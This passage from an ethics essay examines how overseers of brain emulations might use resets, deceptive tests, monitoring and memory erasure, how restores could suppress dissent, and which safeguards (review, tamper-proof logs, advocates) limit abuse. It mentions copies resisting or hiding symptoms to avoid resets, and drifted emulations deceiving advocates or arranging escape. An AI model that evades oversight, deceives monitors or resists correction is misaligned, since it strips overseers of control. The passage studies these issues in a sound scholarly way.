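This rule would cause little trouble if copies rarely objected. In the discussion of Armstrong's plan, one reply to critics was that the scientist only has to stay willing for an hour. Under a runtime cap, a copy would have to stay willing for a career. If 1 per cent of willing copies changed their minds each subjective year, about 39 per cent would have withdrawn consent after fifty years.

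Overseers could also look for people who welcome resets. One respondent to McKenzie and colleagues said that a faithful emulation of someone enthusiastic about emulation would stay enthusiastic, while a doubter's emulation would be unhappy unless the doubter had already accepted the idea. Attitudes to resets should carry over in the same way, at least at first. Choosing people who welcome resets would remove much of the fear that leads copies to hide symptoms. A commenter on Armstrong's post suggested an enlightened Buddhist, who would be calm about impermanence and wouldn't believe in a fixed self to lose.

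But a search for people who don't mind erasure might also find people who are depressed, who think little of themselves or who say whatever the project wants to hear. Overseers could even save a candidate's state on the day she felt most agreeable. *AI Alignment Versus AI Ethical Treatment* (Bradley and Saad, 2025) discusses an extreme version of the problem, a thought experiment by Schwitzgebel and Mara Garza in which engineers build a conscious probe that longs to dive into the Sun and is delighted to do it. If the mission is trivial, the probe's eagerness shows a lack of self-respect, so creating it seems wrong. Choosing a willing adult is less troubling than designing one, since her attitudes are her own. But choosing becomes more like designing if the overseers search through thousands of candidates and moods for the one that objects least.

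A fairer check would be to ask copies shortly before a reset, when they have something to lose, whether they object, and to publish how many do. Overseers should promise beforehand not to reset any copy that objects, and keep that promise. Otherwise, the results would only measure how readily copies submit to a reset they can't refuse.

### The moral cost of test copies

Bradley and Saad argue that making a digital mind safe easily leads to mistreating it. They imagine a company that builds an emulation called Emma from scans of thousands of people. To test her, engineers subject her to betrayal and bereavement, and trick her into thinking she has escaped. When she makes a bad choice, they erase her memory, adjust her and test her again. The final stage of testing takes about ten billion subjective years. Bradley and Saad list ten wrongs the company plausibly commits, including destruction,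 deception, brainwashing, surveillance and confinement.

Emma's case is worse than that of a faithful emulation of one consenting adult, because her makers start with an incoherent average of many brains and spend millions of subjective years turning it into a working mind. But careful overseers would also use staged temptations, constant observation and memory erasure on a normal emulation. Bradley and Saad argue for a strong presumption against creating and aligning such minds until someone can answer these charges, though they don't claim that ethical treatment is impossible.

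One defence of testing is that it prevents more suffering than it causes. If 2 per cent of a template's copies break down each year, a test with 1,000 copies would produce about 20 breakdowns, while using the template for a million working copies would produce about 20,000 a year. Bradley and Saad reply to a similar defence that a generous gift to a stranger can't repair a wrong done to someone else. Whether a later copy counts as a stranger is again the question of identity. A test copy that regards the working copies as itself might see the test as an unpleasant medical examination, but one that regards them as other people is suffering for their benefit and ought to have a choice.

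Informed consent to such tests is also doubtful, since a copy can't be deceived by a test it knows about. The template could agree in general terms to unannounced tests, but hardly to a particular fake bereavement. Sandberg considers it an open question whether an emulation may volunteer for painful or lethal experiments on the understanding that a backup will replace it. Current rules on self-experimentation would forbid it.

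According to the bioethics site BioEdge, Sandberg advises assuming that an emulation could have the same mental properties as the original and treating it accordingly. Some may reply that an emulation feels nothing, so no test can hurt it, but Bradley and Saad think that even a 1 per cent chance of humanlike interests would make tests on Emma's scale hard to justify.

Deleting the copies after a test is the easiest part to avoid, because they could be archived instead. At Hanson's middle estimate of storage costs, archiving three million test copies would cost 0.03 per cent as much as running one emulation at human speed. Archiving the final state from each of the scientist's hourly resets would cost about 0.09 per cent for each year of resets. If people later decided that deletion was killing, they could still wake the archived copies. But Bradley and Saad ask what would ensure that nobody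 eventually destroys the backups, and archiving would also leave many minds for someone to steal. Archiving inspectors whose memories contain state secrets would defeat the purpose of resetting them.

Copies that break down during testing need care, not just storage. Sandberg told Live Science that people would have a duty to care for brain-damaged early emulations and might have no right to switch them off. The same reasoning applies to a healthy emulated person whom a test has driven to despair.

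### Using the safeguards to control minds

Overseers can also misuse a restore to get rid of disagreement. Suppose an emulated adviser refuses to help with an illegal order. The overseers record the refusal as value drift, restore the adviser to its state from the previous week and give the order again in different words. The adviser doesn't know that it has already refused, and the overseers don't have to tell anyone else.

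They could repeat this as often as they liked. If a one-hour conversation has a 1 per cent chance of persuading the adviser, and the attempts are independent, 100 attempts have a 63 per cent chance of success and 300 have a 95 per cent chance. If a fast emulation or AI system did the talking, 300 attempts at *s* = 1,000 would take 18 minutes. The adviser would remember only one conversation, in which it heard a good argument and changed its mind. Overseers could get its consent to resets in the same way, so a signed agreement means little without a reliable record of how many times they asked.

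The same methods could stop a whole society's beliefs from changing. In *Digital People Would Be An Even Bigger Deal*, Karnofsky imagines software that resets a virtual community, including its inhabitants, whenever a different group takes power or a different religion becomes dominant. Citizens could discover that their government was unjust, organise and win an election, then be reset to how they were years earlier, with no memory of it. He finds this disturbing because it could make an authoritarian regime last a very long time. He adds that similar software could prevent dictatorship or protect basic rights.

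*AGI and Lock-in* (2023), a report published by Forethought, describes how an institution might preserve its values for millions of years. It would frequently reset its AI systems or emulations to a tested state. For difficult decisions, it would start several fresh copies, brief them in different ways and have them discuss the answer. A majority vote among many copies would cancel out random drift. The institution could withhold information that made the copies doubt its principles. In the extreme case, it could forbid any reasoning that might change their values, which would end progress in philosophy. According to the report, it is more likely than not that such an institution could practically eliminate internal drift, but the report does not predict that anyone will build one.

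Responsible overseers would use most of these same measures to keep a researcher's values stable. The measures become tyrannical when those in charge treat every change of mind as a fault and nobody outside can overrule them.

### Protections and their limits

Chomanski (2022), in *Sims and Vulnerability*, uses a definition of extreme vulnerability that helps in judging possible protections. One person is extremely vulnerable to another if the first lacks something they need to flourish and can get it only from the second, who can withhold it at will. An emulation depends in this way on whoever runs its computer. Chomanski quotes Sandberg's warning that anyone with access to the system could erase or change the emulation, or copy it without being detected.

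On this definition, an emulation becomes less vulnerable if several independent hosts could run it, or if its host has less discretion. Chomanski favours competing institutions over a single central one. But hosts might cut spending on care to compete, every extra host is another place from which someone could steal a saved state, and an emulation that can move whenever it likes can escape its overseers. A reasonable compromise would be to let an outside body order a transfer if the host breaks the rules.

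**Independent review of restores** reduces the overseers' discretion most directly. They could pause an emulation without approval, but to erase its memories they would need the approval of people they don't employ. The reviewers should ask whether the overseers would want the restore if the emulation had the same symptoms but agreed with them. For an emulation at *s* = 1,000 that breaks down every ten subjective years, a one-day review each time would take up about a fifth of its working time, which seems bearable for a few researchers. A million copies at that speed, with a failure rate of 0.3 per cent per subjective year, would produce about 8,200 cases a calendar day. If three reviewers each spent an hour on every case, over 3,000 people would be needed every day. At that scale reviewers could examine only a sample, along with any case in which the emulation objects. Hourly resets are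 too frequent for individual review, so the reviewers would have to approve the schedule instead.

The emulation shouldn't control its own restores either. Schwitzgebel imagines Shriya becoming severely depressed and ending her life in the hope that a copy from a happier time will do better. That might be a reasonable treatment or a suicide, so somebody should talk to her first. A commenter under *Backup and Death for Humanlike AI* adds that if restored people weren't liable for their erased crimes, someone who didn't mind being restored could use a restore to escape punishment.

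**A right to slow retirement** would give a copy reaching its cap less reason to resist. It would also make restores less drastic, because a restored copy could take over the job while the ill one received treatment at human speed, and neither would have to die. The right is affordable for copies with long careers but not for those that last an hour, which could at most expect storage. Overseers might exploit it by calling indefinite storage retirement, so the law would have to guarantee a minimum amount of subjective time.

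**Tamper-proof logs** would record every start, copy, pause, edit and restore. Each entry would include a short code calculated from the previous entry, so anyone who altered an old entry would have to recalculate all the later ones. If outside bodies held copies of the log, they would notice that the altered version didn't match. The emulation should be able to read its own log, since it could not otherwise find out that it had refused the same order 299 times.

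The host could leave activity out of the log. Inspectors could compare the logged activity with the computing used, but they would easily miss the 300 secret conversations, which would need only as much computing as ten researchers at *s* = 1,000 use in under two minutes. The hardware itself would therefore have to be unable to run a saved state without logging it. Building such hardware, and proving that no other machine held a copy, may be harder than writing the law.

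**Outside advocates** would speak for the emulation. Bradley and Saad conclude that a welfare officer inside the company might be necessary but would be far from enough, because laws and institutions beyond the company also affect the emulation, and its copies may end up in countries that give them no rights. The fictional *FAQ on LoadBear's Instrument of Precommitment* (2015) describes a stronger arrangement, which the template sets up in advance. In it, anyone running a copy must give it uncensored access to at least one of seven outside bodies, among them the Government of Canada. Nobody may edit a running copy unless the copy agrees beforehand or a recognised third party confirms that the edit is necessary.

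Uncensored access protects the emulation only if the overseers can't erase its memory of the conversation or punish it afterwards. The advocate should therefore keep a record and speak to the emulation again whenever it is restored to an earlier state. But an emulation that had drifted badly could use these conversations to deceive the advocate or send out instructions for its escape. Overseers could reasonably limit how much it sends and let a separate security team read the messages, provided neither could block a complaint. Because the advocate could delay an erasure but not release the emulation, a deceived advocate could prolong a pause but couldn't put the emulation back to work.
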